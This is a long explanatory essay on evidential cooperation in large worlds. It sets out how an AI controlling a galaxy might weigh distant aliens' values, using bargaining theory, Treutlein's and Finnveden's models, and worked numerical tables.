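Oesterheld's version of the second case is a species called the Namuhs, who are much more inclined than humans to think about problems like Newcomb's, but care only about other Namuhs. Namuhs could not exist under our laws of physics, so nothing an AI does here could matter to them. The AI therefore has no way to give weight to their values, and they have nothing to gain from cooperating with it. Few people have values this narrow. Someone who cares about all conscious beings but thinks that only her own species is conscious still has universe-wide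 values, because an AI elsewhere could help or harm what she cares about if its region contained beings that met her standard for consciousness.

The animals don't reason about cooperation and have nothing to offer. If the AI finds them on a planet within its reach, how it treats them depends on what distant cooperators want for them, which may not be what the animals would want. Some cooperators might want the AI to relieve the animals' pain. Others might value untouched nature and want the AI to leave the predators alone.

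The fourth case depends partly on whether the makers succeeded in giving the AI their values. If they did, Finnveden treats its values as theirs, so replacing them changes nothing. If the AI is misaligned, its values can count without its makers' approval, and the makers' values can still count if cooperators elsewhere hold them. Oesterheld also wonders whether AIs everywhere might give extra weight to the values of evolved species, who originally held all the power, but he says this is only an intuition.

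In the last case, ordinary bargaining is possible, but acausal cooperation may change how the AI bargains. Suppose the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a side that defects alone gets 3 while the other gets 0. Suppose also that the civilization's values are as common among distant cooperators as human values are, so the AI gives both equal weight and tries to maximize the total.

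| | Civilization cooperates | Civilization defects |
|---|---|---|
| AI cooperates | 4 | 3 |
| AI defects | 3 | 2 |

In a single encounter, the AI should cooperate even if it expects the other civilization to take advantage of it. But if the two meet repeatedly, a civilization that learned this would defect every time, and the total would be 3 instead of 4. Oesterheld concludes that the AI might have to punish defection to some extent, though he leaves the best strategy to further research.

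### The weak and the powerful

Cooperation on these terms resembles preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, giving equally strong preferences equal weight no matter who holds them. The two differ over who counts, since preference utilitarians may include every creature that wants anything. If that includes insects and other very small minds, their preferences could outweigh everyone else's.

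They also differ over power. Oesterheld says that agents in a compromise usually count in proportion to their power, so a billionaire's interests get far more weight than a beggar's even if both cooperate. This is because each side must gain from joining. If the two counted equally, the billionaire would spend half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and get little in return. Oesterheld expects most people to find this weighting unethical.

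In Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a poor man asks a rich woman for money. He tells her that, before either knew who would be rich, he resolved to give her charity if he were the rich one, as long as he predicted that she would do the same for him. An updateless agent might agree, for the same reason that it pays $100 after losing the coin toss. The essay acknowledges that it passes over whether he can predict her thoughts and whether he made his resolution before he knew he was poor. A weak civilization that reasons about such things could make the same appeal to a powerful AI, but alien animals couldn't, because they don't make such resolutions.

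Creatures with no power may still matter a great deal to the outcome. Oesterheld imagines a distant civilization of billions of happy, law-abiding aliens who make art and look ugly to humans. Every year they enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent aliens. A preference utilitarian would count these victims directly, but in a compromise they have no standing of their own because they have nothing to offer.

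Many people would not care about the slaveholders' civilization at all, because it contains no humans. Some would care only about the intelligent aliens and admire what they had built. But Oesterheld suspects that many of those who care about ugly, distant aliens at all also care about the less intelligent ones, and these people would judge the civilization much more harshly. If enough distant cooperators felt this way, slaveholders who wanted their help would have a reason to free the slaves. Humans are in a similar position, because distant cooperators may object to how we treat animals.

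The slaves' protection depends entirely on what the cooperators care about. If they were all art lovers who were indifferent to suffering, the same reasoning would give the slaveholders a reason to make more art but not to free anyone. Someone who thinks the slaves matter regardless of who sympathizes with them is relying on direct moral concern.

### How could anyone know what aliens value?

Oesterheld reports that many people have objected to ECL in conversation by saying that we know too little about alien values to act on them. He found almost no earlier research on the question. CLR suggests assuming that substantial parts of the universe resemble the part we can study.

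One way to estimate aliens' values is to treat humans as a sample. The relevant human values are those about distant things, which can differ from values about things nearby. For example, Oesterheld expects that many people who want cannabis to be legal would be uncomfortable if their own daughter smoked it regularly. Distant aliens will never interact with these people's families, so people's preferences about faraway strangers are the ones that matter to the aliens.

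Oesterheld draws on a 2013 study by the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues, who asked people to picture society in 2050 after changes such as legal marijuana or a large rise in the number of atheists. Participants tended to support a change if they thought it would make people more caring and moral. Its expected effects on crime, poverty or technology predicted support less reliably. If aliens are similar, they might care more about whether the people in our region treat each other well than about how advanced we are. But the study didn't ask about overall welfare, and a devout Jain and a devout Salafi Muslim would probably disagree about what counts as moral. Oesterheld offers the result as an illustration and doesn't think it should guide action yet.

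It would be better to know the values of people who accept acausal cooperation, but very few people do. Among philosophers, preferring to take one box in Newcomb's problem is only weakly related to other views, with correlations of about 0.15 at most. In LessWrong surveys from 2012 and 2013, about ten times as many people would take one box as would take both. The forum's members were also overwhelmingly liberal and unusually concerned about animals, but these values may reflect who joins LessWrong more than what cooperators across the universe value. Oesterheld points out that studying computer users in 1970 would have given a very misleading picture of computer users today.

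The other method is to study how values arise. Natural selection can favor concern for relatives and for those who help in return, so these attitudes may be common among evolved species. Devotion to the Bible or the United States depends on accidents of human history and should be much rarer. Culture also affects which members of a species take up acausal cooperation. For instance, people with minority values have more to gain from it, and people who enjoy strange philosophical arguments are more likely to hear of it. Civilizations that destroy themselves or never expand into space should get less weight than their share of all civilizations, because they control few resources. Explanations of how values arise are easy to invent, and Oesterheld warns against inventing ones that make human customs look universal.

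Even a nearly correct estimate of aliens' values might be useless. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile. An AI that had learned all of them except our dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. Oesterheld thinks this exaggerates the problem, since a boring, happy world would still be far better than one full of suffering. He adds that an AI trying to help aliens doesn't have to hit one exact target. A near miss for one species will benefit another if the values of different species lie close together, with few gaps between them, but it may benefit nobody if they form small, isolated clusters, and no one knows which is the case.

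An AI would also have to choose which version of an agent's values to use. Suppose a thirsty woman asks to drink from a glass of water, not knowing that it is poisoned. Her stated preference is to drink, but her idealized preference, the one she would have if she knew the facts, is not to. Similarly, people who eat meat might object to it if they knew more about farms and slaughterhouses. But moral views are harder to idealize, because someone's final opinion can depend on which arguments she hears first. A 2012 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found such order effects even among philosophers. Oesterheld proposes idealizing agents' values in the way they would want, since we would like them to do the same for us. He admits that it would be very hard to find out what they want.

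People can easily bias these judgments toward their own values without noticing. Oesterheld, who sees nature as full of suffering, is tempted to think that environmentalists would agree with him if they understood evolution better. He realizes that they could just as easily decide that he would agree with them if he spent more time admiring landscapes. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a follow-up to CLR's introduction, describes a related mistake. People with popular values might decide that everyone should do whatever benefits the most value systems, and expect all cooperators to reach the same conclusion. But they find this rule attractive because it favors them, and agents with rare or complicated values don't have that reason to adopt it.

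Finnveden can make only very basic guesses about values that no human holds, such as that aliens would prefer more space to less and cooperative neighbors to aggressive ones. This is far too little to justify devoting resources to a specific alien value, such as filling star systems with crystals. He expects future decision-makers to know much more about which values exist, so today's evidence is a poor guide to what a powerful AI could work out.

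### Evolved aliens and misaligned AIs

Many of the most powerful agents in the universe may be AIs with goals their makers didn't intend. Finnveden thinks ECL gives us less reason to help them than to help evolved aliens, because their minds and the decisions they face probably differ more from ours. They may also not care what happens across the universe, or have no interest in this kind of cooperation. He is unsure whether ECL gives us any reason to care about their values.

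Finnveden is writing about humans deciding what to do now, and his two main reasons are weaker if the decision-maker is a human-aligned AI that controls a galaxy. Its mind might resemble a misaligned AI's more than any evolved creature's, and both AIs would have to decide what to do with vast resources. Oesterheld notes that two AIs explicitly built on the same decision theory might correlate more strongly than two humans. By then, evolved aliens who had managed to align their AIs would also mostly be relying on those AIs to pursue their values. A human-aligned AI might therefore have about as much influence on misaligned AIs as on aligned alien ones, unless the methods that produce aligned AIs also make them reason alike.

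Whether misaligned AIs deserve moral concern is a separate question from whether cooperation gives us a reason to help them. In his essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks whether we should be happy for an AI that flourishes on its own terms with preferences unlike ours. He thinks this may depend on which AI it is. An AI that made paperclips and felt nothing could still be an excellent partner for cooperation. Sympathy would be our only reason to help an AI that had a rich inner life but followed causal decision theory (CDT).

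## How much weight alien values would get

In the simplest case, Oesterheld concludes that an AI should give other cooperators' values the same weight as its own. He supposes that *n* agents with unrelated goals all make the same decision. Each can produce either *s* units of what it values itself, or *t* units of what others value for each of *k* randomly chosen cooperators. If one agent helps others, all *n* agents do, and each has a *k*/*n* chance of choosing that agent as a beneficiary, so it can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *t* = *kt* units. If it helps itself, the others do the same, and it gets only *s*. It should therefore help others whenever *kt* > *s*, even if that means producing 1.01 units for one other cooperator instead of 1 unit for itself.

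Real agents differ in what they own, what they want and what they can do for others, which makes it less clear what equal treatment would mean. Oesterheld gives an example with three players who reason alike and can send each other cake but can't talk.

| Player | Has | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 |
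| 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 |

If the players keep what they have, they get 3, 3 and 1. They would get 5, 4 and 2 if player 1 ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry cake and player 3 with two vanilla cakes. But many other divisions would also benefit everyone, and each player has to guess which one the others have in mind.

### One goal for all cooperators

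Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximize the same compromise utility function, a weighted sum of all their utility functions, each in its own region. If humans and the crystal-lovers were the only cooperators, the AI would maximize

human value + *w* × crystal value

in its galaxy, and the crystal-lovers would maximize the same sum in theirs. The AI would make crystals wherever the crystal value it gained, multiplied by *w*, was greater than the human value it gave up.

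The reason for using a weighted sum is a theorem about social welfare that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that the cooperators and the compromise all rank gambles by expected utility. Suppose also that if every cooperator likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. Then the compromise must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the cooperators' utility functions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and is even consistent with the AI setting *w* at zero and ignoring the crystal-lovers.

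A second argument for everyone using the same weights is that both sides can lose out when each favors itself. Suppose the AI counts one unit of human value as much as three units of crystal value, and the crystal-lovers do the reverse. The AI would refuse to give up 1 unit of human value to produce 2.9 units of crystal value, and the crystal-lovers would refuse the equivalent sacrifice for humans. If both sides made these sacrifices, each would lose 1 unit of what it values and gain 2.9.

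Oesterheld was fairly confident that biased weights always waste gains of this kind, but he had no formal proof. Treutlein (2023) proves in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that agents who maximize different weighted sums waste such gains if the trade-offs they face vary smoothly. The shared weights don't have to be equal, though. If both sides gave human values 90% of the weight, no further trade could benefit both, but the crystal-lovers might have been better off without the compromise.

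Treutlein's proof also assumes that utilities are additive, meaning that what an agent gains from one region doesn't depend on what happens in the others. This is natural for regions that can't affect each other, but some values don't fit. If someone cares about average happiness across the universe, the value of making people happier in one region depends on how many people live elsewhere. Someone who wants the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, to be proved gains nothing from a second proof in another region.

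Additive payoffs also make it simpler to decide whether to cooperate at all. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets nothing. These payoffs are additive, because defecting always gives a player 1 more and the other player 3 less. By the calculation in *Appendix*, a companion document to a LessWrong post on superrationality, a player should cooperate if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the two players' decisions are linked. If a lone defector gets 5 instead, the payoffs are no longer additive, and the threshold lies between one third and one half, depending on what she expects the other player to do if their decisions aren't linked.

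### Setting the weights

Utility has no common unit, so the result of adding up everyone's utility with equal weights depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In the cake example, player 2 values strawberry and vanilla at 4 and 1. Values of 400 and 100 would describe her tastes just as well, but maximizing the unweighted sum would then give her all the cake.

One response is to rescale every agent's utility so that its worst possible outcome is 0 and its best is 1. Oesterheld objects that this can heavily favor some agents. He compares two equally powerful agents. One cares almost entirely about an outcome that can hardly ever be achieved. The other sorts outcomes into good and bad, and most decisions affect which it gets. Maximizing the sum of the rescaled utilities would favor the second agent nearly every time, so the first would have little reason to take part.

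Another option is variance normalization, which scales utilities so that each varies equally across the possible outcomes. Owen Cotton-Barratt has shown that, under certain assumptions, this gives everyone the same voting power. Treutlein rejects it for ECL because it can leave a cooperator worse off than without a compromise. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 unit to add 3 to player 2's payoff. Player 2 can either do what is best for herself or do something that hurts them both. Their utilities have the same variance, so the normalized sum is highest when player 1 makes the sacrifice and gets nothing back.

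The example is slightly unfair, because player 2 has nothing to offer, so no compromise could have helped player 1. But the problem remains if player 2 can also do player 1 a small favor that raises his utility by 0.1 and lowers hers by 0.01. Both could then gain from a modest trade, but variance normalization would still require player 1 to make the whole sacrifice, leaving him 0.9 worse off.

Oesterheld himself proposes choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise. This also involves comparing utilities, but a mistake in the comparison does less damage, since it only divides the gains unevenly and everyone still gains something. He leaves open whether to measure gains against a world with no compromise or against one in which everybody except the agent in question compromises. He also thinks gains should probably be proportional to resources, partly because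 an agent might otherwise gain nothing by joining if other cooperators already represented its values.

Sometimes no set of weights is enough to determine who should get what. In the cake example, the strawberry cakes go to whoever values strawberry most after weighting, and the vanilla cakes to whoever values vanilla most, so at least one player gets nothing unless there is a tie. Weights of 2, 1 and 4 for the three players produce ties and allow a division worth 6, 4 and 2 to them, which is even better than the first one. But a division that gives player 3 all the cake scores just as highly under these weights, so the players would still have to guess who should send what to whom.

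Treutlein therefore recommends choosing the outcome first and working out the weights from it. He favors the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. This is the outcome with the highest product of the players' gains, each measured against what that player would have had without an agreement. Multiplying one player's utility by 100 multiplies every product by 100, so the best outcome stays the same and the players' utilities don't need a common unit. Everyone also ends up better off, because a player who gained nothing would make the product zero.

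The Nash bargaining solution gives more weight to values that more cooperators hold. Suppose two players share one set of values, a third has another, and cooperation produces one extra unit to divide between the two sets. If the shared values get *g*, the product of the three players' gains is *g* × *g* × (1 − *g*). The solution maximizes this product, so it gives the shared values two thirds. The best-known alternative, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, would give them half.

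### Alice and Bob

Treutlein considers a case with two value systems. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and they live in regions that can't affect each other. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's values adds 1 to her utility. Spending on Bob's values has diminishing returns within each region, so *x* units spent in a region add √(2*x*) to his utility.

If each serves only their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Bob's last tenth of a unit adds only about 0.03 to his utility, whereas the first tenth Alice spent on his values would add 0.45, so both could gain from a deal.

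| | Alice spends on Bob's values | Bob spends on Alice's values | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.85 | 3.15 | 11.31 | 3.84 |

Bob gives up 63 percent of his resources and Alice only 18 percent, but both gain. They would do the same if both maximized Alice's utility plus about 1.92 times Bob's, so this is the bargain's compromise utility function. The 1.92 reflects the units used to measure their utilities and doesn't mean that Bob matters more.

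### When nobody knows who the others are

Unlike Alice and Bob, distant civilizations don't know each other's values and resources. In Treutlein's full model, each player is a civilization in its own region and has a type, which determines what it values and what it can do for others. Each player knows its own type and has beliefs about how likely any other player is to have each type, and players of the same type act alike.

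With *n* players, a player's expected utility is what it produces for itself, plus *n* − 1 times what it expects from a random other player. In a large world, the first part hardly matters. The main loss from cooperating is that the other players of the same type also stop working for the values they share. A compromise benefits a type if the gains from other types exceed this loss, after weighting the loss by how common a player expects its own type to be and the gains by how common it expects the other types to be.

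The usual solution concept in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action. With additive utilities, the only Nash equilibrium is for every civilization to serve itself. Treutlein instead uses Wolfgang Spohn's *dependency equilibrium*, a shared set of beliefs about how everyone acts, in which one agent's action can be evidence about the actions of others. The beliefs are in equilibrium if every action a player might take has the highest expected utility for that player, given that they take it.

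Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for every type as the Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. This includes the Nash bargaining solution, so players who expect one another to follow it have no reason to deviate. But the result also covers every other compromise that benefits everyone, so it doesn't help them choose among these. If players' actions are independent, only the Nash equilibrium remains.

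The number of players matters even when players' choices are perfectly correlated. In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two equally likely types of player. A cooperator produces 2 units for each type's values, and a defector produces 3 for her own type's values and none for the other's. With one other player, cooperating is worth at most 4 and defecting at least 4.5, because the other player has the same type half the time, and then defecting is better for both. With ten other players, cooperating is worth 22 and defecting 18 if everyone makes the same choice. Cooperation becomes worthwhile with more than two other players, because what a player produces for her own values is then a small enough part of the total she gets.

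How much each side should give also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein compares two cases, both with equally rich types. In one, utility grows with the square root of the resources spent on a set of values. In the other, it grows with their logarithm, as in a model by Eric Drexler, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount. These figures follow from Treutlein's formulas, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case:

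| Chance that another agent has the other values | Resources given to the other values (square root) | Gain from cooperating (square root) | Resources given to the other values (logarithm) | Gain from cooperating (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

In the square root case, uncommon values get little weight, which is the "double decrease" Armstrong found for acausal trade. In the logarithmic case, an agent gives other values a share equal to the chance that another agent holds them. Treutlein shows that doubts about correlation have the same effect as doubts about how common a type is. An AI that thought most of the agents it correlated with were near-copies would be near the bottom of the table, even if alien values were very common.

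The model assumes that all players start with the same beliefs about how common each type is, and that they make one lasting commitment. Treutlein thinks the shared starting beliefs are unrealistic, at least for humans, and that cooperation might bring smaller gains without them. He presents the model as a contribution to the theory and doesn't think it is ready to guide decisions.

### Compromises that fall apart

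A compromise can benefit everyone and still fail, because some of the cooperators would do better by cooperating only with each other. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players each get 3 without cooperation. Two of them could help each other and get 5 each. They could also help the third player a lot, but she can do little for them. The Nash bargaining solution gives the two 4.33 each and the third player 5.67, so the two would rather leave her out. Giving them 5 each and her 3 is stable, because no group could make all its members better off by leaving.

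If stability matters, values whose holders contribute little will get little weight. But as with other narrow rules, leaving out weaker contributors would be evidence that other groups leave out human values.

In a harder case, no stable deal leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be without cooperation. Two players who get 5 each from separate projects could get 8 each by working on something they both value. A third player benefits from the separate projects, so her payoff would fall from 15 to 5 if they switched. The two would leave any deal that gave them less than 8 each, she would leave any deal that gave her less than 15, and no deal can meet both conditions.

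Treutlein proves that, with additive utilities, a stable outcome always exists if each player measures her gains from a lower baseline, namely what she could get by herself if the others cooperated with each other in the way that was worst for her. The third player would then have to accept less than 15, since the other two could cooperate without her.

This baseline leaves out threats. Including them can lead to unfair results. In one example, a player gets 3 if neither side cooperates but only 2.5 from a bargain that takes threats into account.

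### Too many possible compromises

Cooperators in ECL have the same problem as Clippy and Stapley, who had to guess each other's terms. Alice and Bob, for example, both gain if each spends the same amount, between 1.25 and 2.5 units, on Bob's values. Alice would prefer the lower figure and Bob the higher one.

Treutlein hopes that agents will converge on the Nash bargaining solution because it is simple and follows from a few plausible conditions. He also cites Google Scholar searches, which consistently return more than ten times as many papers for it as for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but admits that this may be because Nash's solution came first and Nash is more famous. These paper counts are very weak evidence about what an alien civilization would find obvious.

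A better reply in some cases is that disagreement may do little harm. Suppose Alice and Bob each follow the version they like best, so that she spends 1.25 units on his values and he spends 2.5 on hers. She gets 11.25 and he gets 3.82, almost as much as under the Nash bargaining solution. Diminishing returns make this possible, because most of the benefit comes from the first units that each gives the other. Another of Treutlein's examples shows that when returns don't diminish, mismatched plans can leave one side worse off than no cooperation would.

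A deeper problem is that an agent can't work out what its choices indicate about others before it chooses, because what it should infer depends partly on how it decides to respond to them. The others face the same difficulty. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's work, connected this to some of his reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans. CLR published much of the early work on these questions, but ECL is not one of its current research priorities, according to its *Overview* of the subject.

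Opportunities to help are also unequal, and agents may learn this only after they have settled on weights. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each control a distant cake machine. One values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and the other does the reverse. Each can send itself one cake or send the other agent 1.2 cakes. Both machines will make the same flavor, but the agents don't know which. Suppose it turns out to be vanilla:

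| | Strawberry lover gets | Vanilla lover gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own cake | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| They choose weights after learning the flavor, and swap | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| They chose equal weights before learning the flavor | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

If both flavors are equally likely, the last column also shows what each agent can expect before learning the flavor, so both would choose to commit early to equal weights. Once the strawberry lover knows the flavor, it gains nothing by keeping this commitment, but an updateless agent would keep it anyway. Similarly, an AI whose galaxy turned out to be far better suited to alien values than to human ones might have to give up most of that galaxy.

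Oesterheld doubts that cooperators need an exact solution. People's rough sense of fairness is enough in most negotiations, and he suggests simple rules for distant cooperation too. For instance, if cooperators are evenly divided on an issue, none of them should spend anything on it. He takes this from the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control should take some of the money they would spend cancelling each other out and give it to a cause they both support.

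### A rough number

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden avoids the bargaining problem by asking how much we should value a benefit to a random distant civilization, compared with an equal benefit to our own values. He defines *f* as the average value overlap, which is how much we care about a benefit to another civilization's values as a fraction of an equal benefit to ours. Suppose we can benefit either our own values by *x* or a random civilization's values by 1. Without ECL, the second option is worth *f* to us, so we should choose it if *x* is less than *f*.

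With ECL, our choice is also evidence about what other civilizations do. The weight changes as follows:

1. Let *S* be the sum of our acausal influence on all *N* civilizations. Let *T* be the same sum with each influence multiplied by that civilization's value overlap with us.
2. If we benefit ourselves, we should expect others to benefit themselves too. We care about this only as far as their values overlap with ours, so it is worth *xT*.
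3. If we benefit a random civilization, we should expect others to do likewise. Each time they do, it is worth *f* to us, for a total of *fS*.
4. So we should help the random civilization if *x* is less than *fS*/*T*, which is the new weight.
5. Let *a* be our average influence on agents who share our values, and *b* our average influence on those who don't, with partial overlap counted proportionally. Then *T* = *Naf* and *S* = *N*(*af* + *b*(1 − *f*)).
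6. Substituting these into *fS*/*T* gives a weight of *f* + (*b*/*a*)(1 − *f*).

The first term is how much we already care about other civilizations' values, and the second is what ECL adds. If *b* equals *a*, the weight is 1 whatever *f* is, which agrees with Oesterheld's result that agents in symmetrical positions should be impartial.

To estimate *f*, Finnveden gives himself a one-in-three chance of ending up with fairly simple values, such as valuing pleasure wherever it occurs, and guesses that a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values would share them. Otherwise, he expects to have complicated values and to care about benefits to other civilizations 10 percent as much as about benefits to his own. This gives *f* = 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1, or about 0.18. He feels "pretty clueless" about *b*/*a* and tries one third. ECL then raises the weight from 0.18 to about 0.45, a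 factor of about 2.5. With these numbers, an agent would help a random civilization if it could benefit that civilization at least 2.2 times as much as its own values. Without ECL, the threshold would be about 5.6 times.

Finnveden calls the numbers "pretty wild guesses" and thinks that with more thought he would put the factor somewhere between 1.5 and 10. The result is very sensitive to both inputs:

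| *f* | *b*/*a* | Weight without ECL | Weight with ECL | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1/3 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 2.5 |
| 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 34 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |

ECL makes the greatest proportional difference to an agent that hardly cares about aliens for their own sake. If an agent already gives them a weight of 0.18, ECL can multiply that weight by at most about 5.6, unless the agent has more influence on strangers than on agents who share its values. The dispute over whether we correlate only with near-copies is about the size of *b*/*a*. If that ratio is as low as 0.01, ECL adds at most 0.01 to the weight, however little the agent cared to begin with.

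Finnveden built the model to estimate the value of making misaligned AIs behave better towards distant civilizations, so his guesses are about the influence of people today, and a human-aligned AI's influence may differ. The model also assumes that other civilizations face a similar choice at similar rates of exchange, which he calls "a bit shaky". An AI that could help aliens unusually easily would learn less from its own choice about what civilizations without that advantage do.

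His estimate leaves out misaligned AIs and civilizations with purely local values. If half of all civilizations belonged to misaligned AIs that we couldn't influence and whose values we didn't share at all, *f* would fall to 0.09 and the weight with ECL to about 0.23. The factor would still be 2.5, because it depends only on civilizations we can influence. He thinks cooperating with misaligned AIs as well would at most double the value of helping a random civilization.

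The weight is also an average over civilizations, and it applies to a benefit that only one of them receives. If many civilizations value the same thing, producing it once benefits all of them, so its total weight for the AI can be far more than 0.45.

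## What an AI would do differently with its resources

Oesterheld's rule of thumb is to serve other agents' goals whenever they gain far more than one's own goals lose. With Finnveden's rough weight of 0.45 on alien values, the gain must be at least 2.2 times the loss.

### One galaxy, before and after

Suppose a human-aligned AI controls a galaxy and considers making crystals in four parts of it. The amounts below are invented.

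| Part of the galaxy | Use without cooperation | Human value lost by making crystals | Crystal value gained | Use with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home worlds | People live there | 50 | 5 | People live there |
| Bright stars far from home | New human civilizations | 10 | 10 | New human civilizations |
| Dim stars | Energy reserves | 1 | 5 | Crystals |
| Large buildings | Ordinary materials | 0.1 | 2 | Crystal |

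The AI multiplies the crystal value by 0.45 and compares the result with the human value lost. It leaves most of the galaxy as it was and changes only the last two rows, where humans lose 1.1 units and the crystal-lovers gain 7.

Giving away the dim stars loses little by human values only if those values have diminishing returns. Someone who thinks a second galaxy of happy people is as good as the first would not agree that the last stars add little. If human values are like that, the gains from cooperation have to come from something other than giving away the dim stars.

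Gains from cooperation could come from using resources in ways that suit several value systems at once. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, points out that these gains are limited. Suppose one person wants as much pleasure as possible, another wants as much freedom as possible, and each owns a galaxy. Even if they found a society that was almost perfect by both standards and built it in both galaxies, each would get only about twice what they had before. A hundredfold gain would require a society that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems, which probably doesn't exist.

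*Universes can specialize* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that if acausal cooperation works, our universe will end up mostly full of whatever it is comparatively good at making. Suppose a star here could produce either 1 unit of what humans value or 10 units of what diamond-lovers value, and a star in the diamond-lovers' universe could do the reverse. Both sides would get ten times as much if each made what the other wanted. The AI would then fill nearly the whole galaxy with diamonds, and almost everything humans valued would exist in the diamond-lovers' universe.

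The post quotes Emery Cooper, who thinks it plausible that universes with different laws of physics should specialize a lot. She also expects compromise goods to matter, because many values concern groups of complex minds and are partly compatible. Specialization seems less important if the large world is just more of the same space, since galaxies that obey the same physics probably offer similar opportunities.

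### Goods that everyone values a little

Forethought describes a third source of gains, which works best when values don't have diminishing returns. It distinguishes idiosyncratic goods, which only one or a few agents value, from consensus goods, which many kinds of agents value.

In its main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something they all value, such as civilizations of happy people. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good and hardly cares about simulations of anyone else.

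If a galaxy of one's own simulations is worth 1, a galaxy of the shared good is worth 0.001. If everyone makes their own simulations, each person gets 1. If everyone makes the shared good, each person gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, without having become less selfish.

Such an agreement is hard to keep. If one person backs out while the others carry on, she gets 1 from her own galaxy and 999.999 from theirs, for a total slightly above 1,000. Everyone has the same temptation, and nobody can exclude her from the benefits, because she only wants the happy civilizations to exist.

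Governments deal with this problem by taxing people. Forethought hoped that voluntary contracts could replace taxes after the arrival of superintelligent AI, but found the problem surprisingly hard to avoid. In one of its models, each of 100 million people can sign a contract to pay $1 toward a shared good if at least 90 percent of them sign. Each person values a dollar spent on the good at 0.001 percent of a dollar spent on herself. A successful contract would give each signer $900 of value for $1, but the chance of success is 0.001 percent because each person hopes that enough others will sign without her.

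Under ECL, the temptation to cheat disappears, because an agent's cheating is evidence that correlated agents cheat too. This also applies to subtler cheating, such as changing her own values so that she no longer cares about the shared good and nobody asks her to contribute.

### The multiplier

When an agent spends a dollar on idiosyncratic goods, correlated agents do the same, but she benefits only from what her copies spend. When she spends it on consensus goods, she benefits from what all the correlated agents who share those values spend. Her gain from switching therefore depends on a ratio, which Forethought calls the multiplier:

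correlated agents who share her consensus values ÷ correlated agents who share her idiosyncratic values

More precisely, each agent should count in proportion to how strongly the decisions correlate.

Take someone who values the idiosyncratic good 1,000 times as much as the consensus good. Suppose *K* agents share her idiosyncratic values, counting herself, and she has an influence of 1 on each of them. Another *M* agents share only her consensus values, and her influence on each of these is *b*. Spending on the idiosyncratic good is worth *K* to her for each dollar, and spending on the consensus good is worth 0.001 × (*K* + *bM*). She should switch when

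(*K* + *bM*)/*K* > 1,000, or *M*/*K* > 999/*b*.

She needs 999 other agents for every copy of herself if *b* is 1, and 99,900 if *b* is 1 percent. Someone who cares only about her own consumption doesn't value what her copies consume, so *K* is 1, and about a hundred thousand weakly correlated agents in the whole universe would be enough.

Forethought suggests that the multiplier could be more than 10<sup>30</sup>, because there are so many possible minds and idiosyncratic things to want. But its three authors disagree about the size because they disagree about how closely an agent's way of deciding is tied to its idiosyncratic values, which is the old question of whether we correlate only with near-copies. Suppose that agents who also share her idiosyncratic values account for 1 percent of her total influence on agents with her consensus values. Then the multiplier is only 100, and she should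 keep her dollar. It exceeds 1,000 only if that fraction is below a tenth of a percent.

### Why a sole ruler would share

Without ECL, the shared good gets funded only if many people hold power and can coordinate. Forethought illustrates this with an example in which people spend $100 trillion on basics, simulations of themselves, and the shared good. Basics are things like food and shelter, which quickly lose their appeal as people get more of them. In the example, people value simulations of themselves 5 billion times as much as the shared good. The first three rows of the table are Forethought's, and the last applies the same formula to a ruler who follows ECL and has a multiplier of 10 billion.

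| Who decides | Basics | Own simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |
| One ruler who follows ECL | $100 | $0 | Nearly $100 trillion |

An ordinary ruler spends almost everything on himself because he has nobody to coordinate with. The ruler in the last row is just as selfish, but he treats his choice as evidence about what billions of other agents will do, many of them rulers of their own worlds. An AI that served a single dictator might therefore devote most of a galaxy to things that other people and aliens value, as long as he had universe-wide values and he or his AI accepted ECL.

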